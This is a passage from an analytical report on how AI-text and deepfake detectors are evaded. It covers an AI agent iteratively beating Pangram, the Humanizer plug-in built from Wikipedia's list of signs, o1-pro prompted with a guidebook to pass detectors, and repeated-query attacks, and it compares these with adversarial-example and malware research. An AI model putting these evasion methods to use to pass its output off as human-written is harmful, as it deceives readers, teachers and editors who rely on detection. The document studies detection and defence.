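OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. In the March test by Ren and colleagues, Pangram 3.2 labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's versions of 100 human-written abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it correctly labelled all the originals as human-written.

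Pangram had reported a very different figure on 6 March, when Masrour (2026) wrote in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* that the detector had flagged 1,135 of 1,141 GPT-5.4 samples (99.5%) as fully AI-written, though Pangram had not trained it on that model's output.

Chance can't explain the gap, because with 100 abstracts, a measured rate of 34% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 25% to 44%. Ren and colleagues suggest that their texts may have been shorter or that their prompts and subject matter may have differed from Pangram's training data. Pangram made its samples with the same system that produces its training data, so they may have resembled that data unusually closely. But Pangram caught nearly all the abstracts that older models wrote from the same human originals, so the kind of text alone can't explain the low detection rate. Something about GPT-5.4's scientific writing was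 new to the detector.

According to Pangram's *Model Card* (2026), version 3.3 came out in May and improved detection of GPT-5.4. A minor revision followed on 15 May, so version 3.3 arrived roughly eight to ten weeks after GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues found that version 3.3.2, from 18 May, did much better on the GPT-5.4 abstracts. Pangram had aimed the update mainly at newly released models and promised that it would not increase false positives.

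Scientific writing remained a weak point when someone tried to evade detection. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports a test by Epoch AI in which Pangram 3.3.2 missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text, but 25% when newer language models imitated a particular scientist's style from five samples. Pangram 4 followed in the summer. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents* (2026) gives the company's own figure of 98.83% detection across 13 humanizers. Those were existing tools, and Ren and colleagues didn't run their agent against Pangram 4.

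Masrour writes that Pangram had access to GPT-5.4 within an hour and planned to add the model's output to its training data. Pangram spent the following weeks on training, testing and other improvements, and may also have waited because its own results gave it little reason to hurry. Publishing samples of an evasion method can't shorten that part of the delay.

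## Publishing how detection works: deepfake detectors and Wikipedia's list of signs

Evaders can also learn from what people working on detection make public. If a company lets anyone check content against its detector, evaders can practise on it. Volunteers who publish the signs they look for also tell evaders what to remove.

### The detection dilemma

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered, often to show a real person saying or doing something they never did. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue that the more accessible a deepfake detector becomes, the more easily people can get around it. They worked with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights groups, and ran no experiments. They consider what an adversary could do at each of five levels of exposure, listed here from most to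 least.

| Exposure | What outsiders get | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The complete working detector | Run it privately without limit and train a generator to beat it |
| Open access queries | Nearly unlimited verdicts | Submit altered copies until one passes |
| Public untrained model | The design, without the trained weights | Rebuild it, given enough data, skill and computing power |
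| Controlled access service | Verdicts for approved users only | Steal an approved user's password, at the risk of being noticed |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that it exists | Hope that the detector was never trained on this kind of fake |

The first level is the most dangerous because developers train many deepfake generators against a second network, called a discriminator, that learns to tell generated footage from real footage. A public detector can take the discriminator's place, so each improvement in public detection also gives developers a better discriminator to train against. Once one skilled person has trained a generator this way and shared it, people with no technical skill can use it.

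Publishing only the design slows down everyone except the best-resourced adversaries. A state intelligence agency could train a copy on its own data. The copy would have somewhat different weaknesses from the original, but a fake that passed the copy would be more likely to pass the original.

Text detectors also differ in how easily outsiders can use them. Anyone can download Binoculars and RADAR, and anyone willing to pay can get verdicts from GPTZero and Pangram. Turnitin mostly serves institutions, so outsiders have fewer chances to practise against it. That may be one reason the humanizer seller on AppSumo could not get past Turnitin in 2025, though the seller also had a commercial reason to work on other detectors first.

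Someone with ordinary access to a detector can find a weakness in days. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* describes how a journalist tested Pangram in 2026 and noticed that it often labelled AI text as human when the text rhymed or repeated itself. Pangram then mislabelled 86% of 588 samples built around this weakness. The journalist was still fairly impressed by the detector, and the finding is of little use to students because few essays rhyme. But slightly reordering the words of a short passage could also change Pangram's label. Indicator offers all 2,154 test samples to its paying members, who could include both Pangram and humanizer makers.

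### How many tries a detector survives

Leibowicz and colleagues describe how someone with open access to a detector could get a deepfake past it. The person adds slight random changes to the deepfake to produce many copies, then submits them one after another. By their calculation, a detector with 99.9% accuracy will pass one of these copies after 1,000 tries on average.

If each copy has the same probability *p* of passing, and the tries are independent, the average number of tries is 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.001, that is 1,000. The chance that at least one of *n* copies passes is

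1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This comes to about 10% after 100 copies, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

The calculation treats accuracy as if it were the detection rate. Suppose a company tests a detector on 1,000 videos, 10 of them fake, and the detector makes one error, missing a fake. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but it missed 10% of the fakes. At that rate, an evader would need only about ten tries to get a fake past the detector.

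The tries also may not be independent, because copies of one video are nearly identical and a detector will tend to treat them alike. Suppose that 1% of altered copies pass for one fake in ten, and none pass for the other nine. The average pass rate is still 0.1%, but the owner of the first fake needs only about 100 tries, while the other nine owners will never succeed by adding random noise. Whenever pass rates differ between videos, the average number of random tries is higher than 1,000, because the average of 1/*p* is higher than 1 divided by the average *p*.

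But a real evader doesn't have to make changes at random. If the detector returns a score, the evader can keep only the changes that lower it. The AI agent that attacked Pangram in Ren and colleagues' experiment revised its instructions after seeing each set of verdicts, and it needed only ten sets. The figure of 1,000 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum, but it does show that a detection rate measured on one attempt per item is a poor guide to how well a detector works when people can consult it repeatedly.

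Limiting each user to 20 checks lowers the chance of success in the original example to 2%. Someone who controls 50 accounts can still make all 1,000 checks, so a company also has to watch for suspicious patterns of use. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a spy who steals a reporter's password to a restricted detector and runs so many checks in a short time that the company locks the account.

### Unfamiliar content defeats secret detectors too

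Secrecy makes it harder to design an attack on a detector, but it doesn't help the detector recognize kinds of content missing from its training data.

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 competition with $1 million in prizes, is an early example. Teams trained their detectors on videos that Facebook had filmed and altered for it, and Facebook then ranked the detectors on videos from real users. Leibowicz and colleagues report the results of two leading entries.

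| Entry | Accuracy on Facebook's own videos | Accuracy on users' videos | Rank on Facebook's videos | Rank on users' videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor 1 | about 83% | about 57% | 1 | 905 |
| Competitor 2 | about 82% | about 65% | 4 | 1 |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The users had not made their videos to fool these detectors, so an adaptive attack can't explain the drop. The cause was distribution shift, a change in the kind of content being tested. Results on familiar material were also a poor guide to choosing a detector. The one that ranked first on Facebook's own videos did worse than 904 others on the users' videos.

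A detector with 65% accuracy is useless for scanning a whole platform, where nearly all videos are genuine. Suppose a platform checks 1 million genuine videos and 100 deepfakes, and the detector classifies 65% of each correctly. It would catch 65 deepfakes and wrongly flag 350,000 genuine videos. Even with 99.9% accuracy on both, it would wrongly flag 1,000 genuine videos, and about 91% of its flags would be false.

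Deepfakes and detectors have both changed a great deal since 2020, but detectors still do worse on unfamiliar material. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues released Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes and genuine media that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors did far worse on it than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

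Text detectors have the same problem, as Pangram's misses on GPT-5.4's abstracts showed. Greater secrecy would not have prevented those misses, and it was outside testers who reported them. Leibowicz and colleagues argue that if detectors are kept too private, fewer researchers will work on detection and most defenders will never get the latest improvements.

### Wikipedia's guide and the Humanizer plug-in

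A written list of signs reveals much less than a working detector, but anyone can use it immediately. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors, has tracked AI-written text on Wikipedia since late 2023. In 2025 the group published a guide based on its experience with thousands of cases. The guide advises editors to look for several signs together before concluding that a chatbot wrote an article.

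Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing also explains why the signs exist. Language models tend to produce the statistically likely phrase, so they replace unusual facts with general praise. In the guide's example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become the grander but less informative "a revolutionary titan of industry". Other signs include vague claims about what experts think and remarks to the chatbot's user that someone pasted into the article.

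In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a free plug-in for Claude Code. Open Source For You's *Claude Plugin Turns Wikipedia’s AI Tells Into Evasion Tools* reports that it prompted Claude to avoid 24 patterns from Wikipedia's guide. Ars Technica and The Verge covered the release. According to Briefly's *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide*, which summarizes The Verge's story, Chen said the plug-in would update automatically when the guide did. By version 2.9.1, the plug-in's instruction file, *Humanizer*, listed 33 patterns.

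The volunteers had spent about two years collecting examples, and Chen could turn their list into a tool by giving it to a language model. Detector makers would gain much less from it, because their classifiers already learn the patterns from millions of examples without anyone naming them.

The editors never meant the list as a set of writing rules. In October 2025, three months before the plug-in, they wrote in the guide that it was "not a ban on certain words, phrases, or punctuation", as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). By October 2026 they had also asked fellow editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem to fix, since "that could just make detection harder". This warning to people cleaning up articles applies equally to the plug-in. Inflated wording often points to something worse, such as an invented source. If someone removes the wording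 and leaves the source, the article is still wrong and the next editor has less reason to check it.

The guide changes as language models change. In October 2026, it listed these as the most common signs in new AI text: leftover formatting code, AI-written edit summaries, disclaimers about the availability of sources, vague statements that things are connected, and stock phrases about media coverage. Some of these come from how people paste text into Wikipedia, and a tool that only rewrites sentences may leave them in place. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has also automatically warned users who paste text containing hidden data from major chatbots.

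*Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examines how editors use the signs in practice, based on all 11,882 uses of Wikipedia's "AI-generated" warning tag between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors gave a reason for about half of them. Much of the wording of these reasons comes from the guide, so publishing a sign also shapes what editors notice next. Editors kept adding new reasons over time, which suggests that any fixed list will become outdated. But three people placed about 70% of the tags, so the reasons mostly reflect the habits of a few editors.

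The tags can't show whether the plug-in made AI text harder to spot. Editors rarely gave reasons before December 2025, so there is almost no earlier record to compare with. Morgenstern and colleagues also didn't check whether the tagged text was AI-written.

They also surveyed high school and college students in Vermont, whose ideas about AI writing partly contradicted the editors'. Students saw a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while Wikipedia editors looked for enthusiasm and promotional language. Neutral prose suits an encyclopedia article but often doesn't suit a student essay, so a writer who used Wikipedia's list to disguise a personal essay could make it more suspicious to classmates.

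### Whether avoiding the signs works

For Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder*, a reporter tried the plug-in on a passage of about 50 words that Claude had written about artificial intelligence. The reporter thought the result still sounded unnatural, and GPTZero rated it 100% AI-written. One short passage can't establish how often the plug-in works. The failure is unsurprising, though, because the original was a string of vague statements. A rewriting tool can remove inflated words, but it can't determine which specific facts the passage should have included.

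*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested the same idea a year earlier in a larger experiment. Nine freelance readers judged nonfiction articles, and each test included 30 articles from American publications and 30 AI articles with the same titles. In the first test, the five readers who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The other four did little better than chance, catching 56.7% and wrongly flagging about 52%, yet they were nearly as confident.

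Only the five experienced readers took part in the later tests. Before the last one, Russell and colleagues paid each of them $45 for a list of the clues they used. The team combined the lists into a guidebook, gave it to OpenAI's o1-pro model, and told the model to write articles that would pass a detector that followed the guidebook. The table compares the results with those for ordinary o1-pro articles.

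| Reader or detector | Ordinary articles caught | Articles written with the guidebook caught | Human articles wrongly flagged in the guidebook test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| The reader it fooled most | 16.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Pangram, version for humanized text | 100% | 96.7% | 10.0% |
| Pangram, standard version | 100% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| GPTZero | 76.7% | 46.7% | 3.3% |
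| Fast-DetectGPT | 86.7% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| Binoculars | 73.3% | 6.7% | 0% |

The guidebook worked well against several automatic detectors but failed against the group of people who had supplied it, partly because the five readers looked for different things. One noticed names that language models often use, another judged whether quotations sounded natural, and a third followed how the article developed. The reader who missed every AI article had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro's articles contained plenty of both.

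The model also failed to remove every sign, and it developed new habits despite knowing the list. Its articles quoted real people more often, as the guidebook had encouraged, but gave them titles such as "Dr." far more often than human journalists do. Tech Brew similarly predicts of the plug-in that if many chatbots avoid the same words and constructions, the avoidance may itself become a sign.

Each percentage comes from only 30 articles, and the two tests used different articles, so small differences mean little. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 88%. The readers also became less confident when judging the guidebook articles. Both o1-pro and the detectors date from around the start of 2025, so GPTZero's 46.7% doesn't show how well it performs now.

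Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and used it as a detector. The share of ordinary o1-pro articles it caught rose from 57% to 80%, though it wrongly flagged two of the 30 human articles instead of one. When o1-pro had used the guidebook too, GPT-4o caught only 3%, a single article. The guidebook lowered detection when the team used OpenAI's o1 as the detector instead.

Another way to evade detectors is to have a model imitate a particular person's writing. Epoch AI's style-imitation test used 297 imitations across blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram missed 10% of them, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The figures for Pangram and GPTZero fall to 6% and 9% if a "mixed" verdict counts as a detection. All three detectors had their highest miss rates on scientific writing. The results show that evaders can do fairly well without any published account of how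 detection works. They don't show whether imitation works better than giving the model a list of signs to avoid, because Epoch AI didn't test such a list.

### Who needs access, and to what

Journalists need detectors to check suspicious videos before they publish. Human rights groups need them for this too, and also to defend genuine footage of abuse if a government dismisses it as a deepfake. Neither group benefits from a detector that only large technology companies can use.

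Access to detectors also lets outsiders find errors. In the same tests, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 passages of published fiction written before ChatGPT, while Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Epoch AI was able to measure this because it could buy ordinary access to all three. If Originality.ai had been available only to approved customers, novelists might have had no independent evidence that it was less reliable on fiction.

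However, every visible use of a detector gives evaders some information. Leibowicz and colleagues rank a platform's actions by how much they reveal. Immediately removing or labelling a video reveals the most, because the uploader learns at once that this version failed. A delayed response reveals less, and a response that doesn't identify the video reveals less still. Publishing only the total number of deepfakes on the platform gives an evader no useful information. But delaying or withholding responses also makes a detector less useful, since a label added a week late may come after millions of people have watched the video.

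They recommend different levels of access to detectors. A small group of trusted specialists would use the strongest ones, mainly on content that could affect millions of people. Journalists and civil society groups would get somewhat weaker ones through organizations that vet users, with limits on use and training in interpreting results. They warn that groups in poorer countries could be left out unless someone pays for vetting and training there. They acknowledge that some researchers object to secrecy in principle, but reply that fraud prevention has often depended on keeping methods secret for a time.

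Explaining a detector's verdict creates a similar conflict. A student accused of using AI can't argue with a bare score. Identifying the passages that raised suspicion gives the student something to answer, but it also shows an evader what to rewrite. The student only needs an explanation of one verdict after an accusation, so schools could provide that without allowing unlimited checks before submission, which would reveal far more.

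Human readers can explain their judgments, and the five in Russell and colleagues' experiment were as accurate as the best detector. At $2 per reader for each article, a panel of five costs $10, which is reasonable for a disputed case with serious consequences. Routine checks would be too expensive, since 10,000 essays would cost $100,000.

Published signs are riskier when inexperienced readers use them. The four readers who did little better than chance treated any fancy word or neutral tone as evidence of AI. Even the experts sometimes mistook human articles for AI because of words such as "delve" and "crucial". Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns editors not to rely too much on their own judgment or solely on detectors, and it says a high detector score isn't grounds for fast-track deletion. People who copy the list without these warnings may mostly learn new reasons to accuse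 each other of using AI.

### Laws that require public detection tools

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than 1 million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool. The tool must let people check whether the company's own system made or altered a file, and must report any provenance data (embedded information about the file's origin) it finds. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and requires large online platforms to show users provenance data from January 2027.

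The act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't require a company like Pangram or Turnitin to open its detector. Each tool also only has to detect one company's output, so a journalist with a suspicious video may have to try several. None of them has to detect a deepfake made with an open model on someone's own computer.

Of the five exposure levels, the act's requirement is closest to open access queries. The act also requires companies to let other programs use the tool automatically, which would make it easier for someone to keep altering an image and checking it again until the tool found nothing.

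The damage would be limited if the tool looked only for marks the company itself embedded. An evader who removes them from one picture doesn't learn how to get past a detector that looks for visual flaws. Leibowicz and colleagues favour embedded marks because software identifies them much more reliably than it recognizes unmarked fakes. They expect marks to stop casual users of consumer apps, but not a state intelligence agency.

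Under the act's security exception, a company may place reasonable limits on access to its detection tool in response to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its generative AI system. The exception doesn't mention risks to the detector, so a company that wanted to cap the number of checks because people were using them to practise evasion would have to argue that this also put the generator at risk.

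## Training on known attacks in image recognition and malware detection

For more than a decade, researchers have published attacks on image classifiers and trained defences against them. Antivirus developers train their detectors on malicious files that companies and researchers share. Researchers in both fields have had more time than those working on AI-text detection to learn what such training achieves. Image researchers have also measured how much training on one attack helps against another.

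### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. For example, a classifier may label an altered photo of a truck as a frog, even though any person would still see a truck. Researchers usually limit the size of the change. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photos of ten kinds of object. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for most people to notice.

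Ordinary networks fail this test. A normally trained network on RobustBench's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, classified 94.8% of unaltered photos correctly and none of the attacked ones.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the defender's task as two nested problems:

min_*θ* E_(*x*, *y*) [ max_(*δ* ∈ *S*) *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

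Here *x* is a photo, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's weights and *S* the set of changes *δ* that the attacker may make. *L* measures how wrong the network is, and E is the average over all photos. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each photo that makes the network most wrong. The defender then has to find the weights that keep the average of these worst cases as low as possible, which is the outer problem.

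Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of photos, a program works out which way to shift every colour value to increase the network's error, shifts the values slightly in that direction, trims any change over the limit, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered photos with their correct labels. This training changes the network's weights, so the program has to search again for the next batch.

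On CIFAR-10, this training produced a network that correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered photos and 45.8% of photos altered by the strongest attack the team tried. The same kind of network, trained normally, correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered photos, so the protection reduced ordinary accuracy.

When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a weak attack that takes only one large step, the networks learned to recognize its narrow range of outputs and had no resistance to the stronger attack, which takes many small steps. A detector trained only on a crude humanizer could likewise fail to catch text from a better one.

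### How published defences fared

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and got past all of them.

One of the ten detection methods resembles a text detector trained on humanized samples. It trained the network on adversarial images, which it learned to put in a separate class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of new adversarial images from an attacker who didn't know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner used the same attack against the network and its detector together, every attempt succeeded, and the changes to the images were on average only 10% larger than those needed without the detector.

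Hiding the detector's weights hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a copy of the detector and designed images to fool the copy. The original detector missed 98% of those images.

Another detector worked on the digits only because the borders of those images are almost always pure black, and the attacks had left faint marks there. It found no difference between attacked and unaltered colour photos, which have no such borders. The numbered steps in RAID's recipes misled text detectors in much the same way.

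A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Most attacks calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to fool the network. Seven of the nine defences made this calculation fail or give misleading results, so standard attacks failed, but the networks were still easy to fool with other methods. Athalye and colleagues fully circumvented six of the seven and partly circumvented the other.

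One of the seven defences recoded each colour value as a string of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack cut this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the recoding. The recoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained against a strong one. Mądry and colleagues' method, one of the two defences that didn't depend on misleading the attacker, still had 47% accuracy.

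By 2020 nearly all developers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Many of the developers had tested with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own.

| Study | Defences examined | Circumvented | Already tested with adaptive attacks | Code available |
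|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | almost none | 3 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly | about a third | 4 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | nearly all | 13 |

Each study also changed what counted as a proper test. Carlini and Wagner urged developers to use the strongest known attacks, assume the attacker knows the defence, report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and publish their code. Athalye and colleagues added a list of warning signs. For example, if random guessing finds adversarial images that a gradient attack missed, the attack is faulty and the defence may not be robust. They also asked for a new adaptive attack whenever developers modify a defence.

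Tramèr and colleagues described how they found each attack, because earlier papers had mostly presented only the final, successful attack. They concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. That may no longer be true, at least for text, since Ren and colleagues had an AI agent do most of this work against text detectors in 2026.

Publishing these attacks clearly helped defenders, because it stopped researchers from building on defences that didn't work. It also risked little harm, because most of the defences were research prototypes with few users, whereas schools already rely on detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues told the developers of all 13 defences before publishing, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

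### Where image defences stand now

RobustBench runs the same set of strong attacks, called AutoAttack, on every network submitted to it. Its organizers admit that adaptive attacks are better but say such attacks take too much time and can't be standardized. The organizers therefore restrict the kinds of network they accept, and add the results of adaptive attacks when outsiders supply them.

In the rankings from late 2020, a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method kept 44.0% accuracy, close to the original 45.8%. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 kept less than 2%. The top-ranked network, which had trained on extra photos, kept 65.9%. A network of the same size trained without them kept 57.1%, so more data, rather than a new kind of defence, accounted for much of the improvement.

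CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a separate list for the same test, gives a top score of 71.1% for a network from 2023. It has only three entries, so a newer network may have done better. Still, after years of open competition on a small, fixed problem, the best network listed misclassified nearly three in ten photos under changes that people barely notice.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can fool the network. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that changes of that size are typically too small for a person to see, and that these defences require a lot of computing. It also says that adversarial training doesn't transfer to other kinds of attack, though experimental results on this are more mixed.

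### Attacks left out of training

Outside the laboratory, attackers don't have to stay within a limit on pixel changes. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a formal definition of the problem. Let *S* be the changes a defence trained against and *T* the changes an attacker can actually make. The attacker is unforeseen if *T* contains everything in *S* and more. The worst case over a larger set can't be milder than over a smaller one, so

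max_(*δ* ∈ *T*) *L* ≥ max_(*δ* ∈ *S*) *L*

A defence's accuracy against the worst known attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against an unforeseen attacker. Only an experiment can show how much lower the real figure is.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on photos of 100 kinds of object, each against one of eight attacks. Besides limited pixel changes, the attacks included warping the picture and adding computer-generated fog or snow, placed where it would confuse the network most. They scored each network on attack *A* as

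score(*A*) = 100 × Σₖ acc(*A*, *k*) / Σₖ best(*A*, *k*)

where *k* runs over six strengths of the attack, acc is the network's accuracy and best is the highest accuracy of any network trained on *A* itself. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does about as well against an attack it has never seen as a network that trained on it.

The table gives some of the results. "Per-pixel" training limits the change to each colour value, and "whole-image" training limits the combined size of all the changes. The last column gives the average result across six attacks that none of these networks had trained on.

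| Training | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Score on per-pixel attack | Score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel, limit of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel, limit of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel, limit of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Whole-image, second-highest limit | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, highest limits | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

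Tests on unseen text attacks have lacked this comparison. Training on a different attack raised the score from 14.0 to 50.7, about 43% of the way to 100. Training on known attacks therefore helped against new ones, but much less than having the new attack to train on. Whole-image training greatly improved the scores on warping and snow, but not on fog. One of the six unseen attacks was also less new than the others, because it was just another way of limiting pixel changes.

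Training on stronger versions of one attack eventually made models worse at handling unseen attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the limit on changes to each pixel from 4 to 16, the score on the training attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the score on unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only on the training attack would have missed this decline. Adding a second attack to training barely helped. It raised the best score on unseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9 and doubled the computing required.

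General improvements in training helped as well. AugMix, which randomly mixes ordinary distortions into the training photos and uses no attacks, raised one network's unseen score from 13.2 to 23.2. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered photos, whereas adversarial training reduced it.

In a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks. They used eight of them in a harder test with 1,000 kinds of object, and this time reported plain accuracy. A standard network classified 1.6% of attacked photos correctly, compared with 10.0% after per-pixel training and 13.9% after whole-image training. DINOv2, a much larger network trained on a huge collection of images without any adversarial training, did best, at 27.7%. It differs from the standard network in both size and training data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

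For text detectors, this suggests that training on a broad range of ordinary AI and human writing may improve detection of new humanizers as much as training on more samples from old ones. Pangram outperformed GPTZero by 36 points on humanized essays before Pangram had trained on any, which is consistent with this.

Kang and colleagues released code for the attacks with both versions of the paper and asked developers not to train on the held-out attacks. As with RAID's leaderboard, the test stays useful only if developers comply.

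### Shared malware samples

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or locking files for ransom. Antivirus companies exchange samples under private agreements, which leaves most academic researchers without enough data. The EMBER dataset, first released in 2018, gave researchers a public collection of features extracted from malicious and harmless files.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to the EMBER dataset. It covers 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, a website that checks each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus products. The team collected files that were new to the site in each of 64 weeks and looked up the verdicts again at least 90 days after each file first appeared. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared.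 They discarded everything in between, which makes the dataset easier to classify than the files an antivirus product handles in practice.

The release contains measurements of each file, labels, code and 14 trained classifiers, but not the files themselves. Someone with access to VirusTotal's data service can use the code to download the files. The measurements are enough to train a detector, but nobody can infect a computer with them. The trained classifiers are more useful to attackers, who can practise evading them in private.

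With GPT-4o's help, Joyce and colleagues sorted a sample of papers that cite the original EMBER. They found that 36.2% were about defence and 18.1% were about attacks, such as evading malware detectors. Most of the others were surveys, new datasets or work on general methods. These figures are only a rough guide to who used EMBER, because they leave out criminals, who don't publish, and because some papers on attacks probably helped defenders.

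A malware author can upload a file to VirusTotal to see which products flag it, then change the file and try again. But each upload also makes a copy available to researchers and antivirus companies. Joyce and colleagues didn't measure how often malware authors test files this way, or whether it helps them.

### How quickly malware detection goes out of date

Joyce and colleagues note from earlier research that malware detectors tend to do worse on files newer than their training data. Their own test found little sign of this over a short period. A classifier trained on files from the first 52 weeks caught 94.5% of the malware from the next 12 weeks, at a 1% false positive rate. They reported one figure for all 12 weeks and didn't retrain the classifier, so the result doesn't show how far detection would fall in a year or how much of that loss retraining would recover.

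The result is good partly because most new malware is a variation on old malware. Twelve families, or groups of related programs, account for 34% of the malicious files. The team identified 75 families that first appeared in the last 12 weeks and had at least ten files each, and together they made up under 1% of the malware from that period. Including smaller families and files without a family label would raise that share.

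The classifier did worse on these new families, and much worse on a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. For both tests, Joyce and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged files that are truly malicious, and averaged it across different thresholds. The classifier scored 0.90 out of 1 on the new families and 0.57 on the challenge set. Precision falls when malware is rare, so these scores can't be compared with the 0.997 from the main test, in which half the files were malicious. Rarity can't explain why the challenge set was harder than the new families, though, because malware was rarer in the new-family test.

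The challenge set is also indirect evidence of recovery. No product flagged these files in the first scan, but at least five did in a scan a month or more later, after the companies had updated their products. However, the set includes only files that the products eventually caught. Malware that every product still missed would be labeled "harmless" in the dataset, so the challenge set can't show what share of missed files antivirus companies later catch.

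Text detectors can become outdated much faster, as Pangram's misses on GPT-5.4's abstracts showed. A new malware family usually starts small, but millions of people can switch to a new chatbot within weeks.

### Four differences from AI-text detection

| | Images | Malware | AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change | A fixed size, such as 8 out of 255 | No fixed size, but the program must still work | No fixed size, and the meaning only has to survive roughly |
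| True label after the change | Stays the same, and people can check it | Stays the same if the program still does harm | Depends on who wrote the text, which readers may be unable to tell |
| Harmless content | Changes slowly | Changes as developers release new software | Changes, and recent samples may contain AI text |
| Fresh labelled attacks | A program makes them during training | New files arrive daily, and reliable labels take a month or more | Immediate for tools the detector maker can run, otherwise slow or unavailable |

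Adversarial training is possible in image recognition because the permitted changes to a photo all lie close to the original, so a program can search them fairly thoroughly. An essay can be changed into any text that makes roughly the same points, and no program can search all of those texts. RADAR trained its detector against a single paraphraser, which covers a tiny part of that range. Malware is closer to text than to images in this respect, since an author can repackage a whole program without changing what it does.

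A more basic problem is that the label "AI-made" describes a text's history, and a reader may find no trace of that history in the words. Labels for images and malware are easier to check. A truck in a slightly altered photo is still a truck, and Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that their attacks left the pictures recognizable. An analyst can run a suspicious program and watch what it does. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a text is AI-made, for example when a student rewrites half of a chatbot's essay, and more training data won't settle that disagreement.

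Harmless software and human writing both change over time, but only antivirus developers can easily keep their examples current. The EMBER2024 dataset contains equal numbers of new harmless and malicious files for each week, so a classifier can learn what current software looks like. Developers of text detectors can't be sure that people wrote the new essays they collect, and older human texts gradually become less representative.

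Labelling can be faster for text detectors than for antivirus products. A company that runs AI drafts through a humanizer knows at once that the output is AI-made, without waiting a month for other products' results to converge. But if students use a tool the company doesn't know about, the company may never get reliable labels, because submitted essays don't come with a record of how students wrote them.

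### When attack material reaches defenders

Image research supports publishing code rather than samples. Adversarial training needs new attacks on the current network at every step, and a fixed set of altered photos can't supply them. The GradEscape experiment on text supports the same conclusion.

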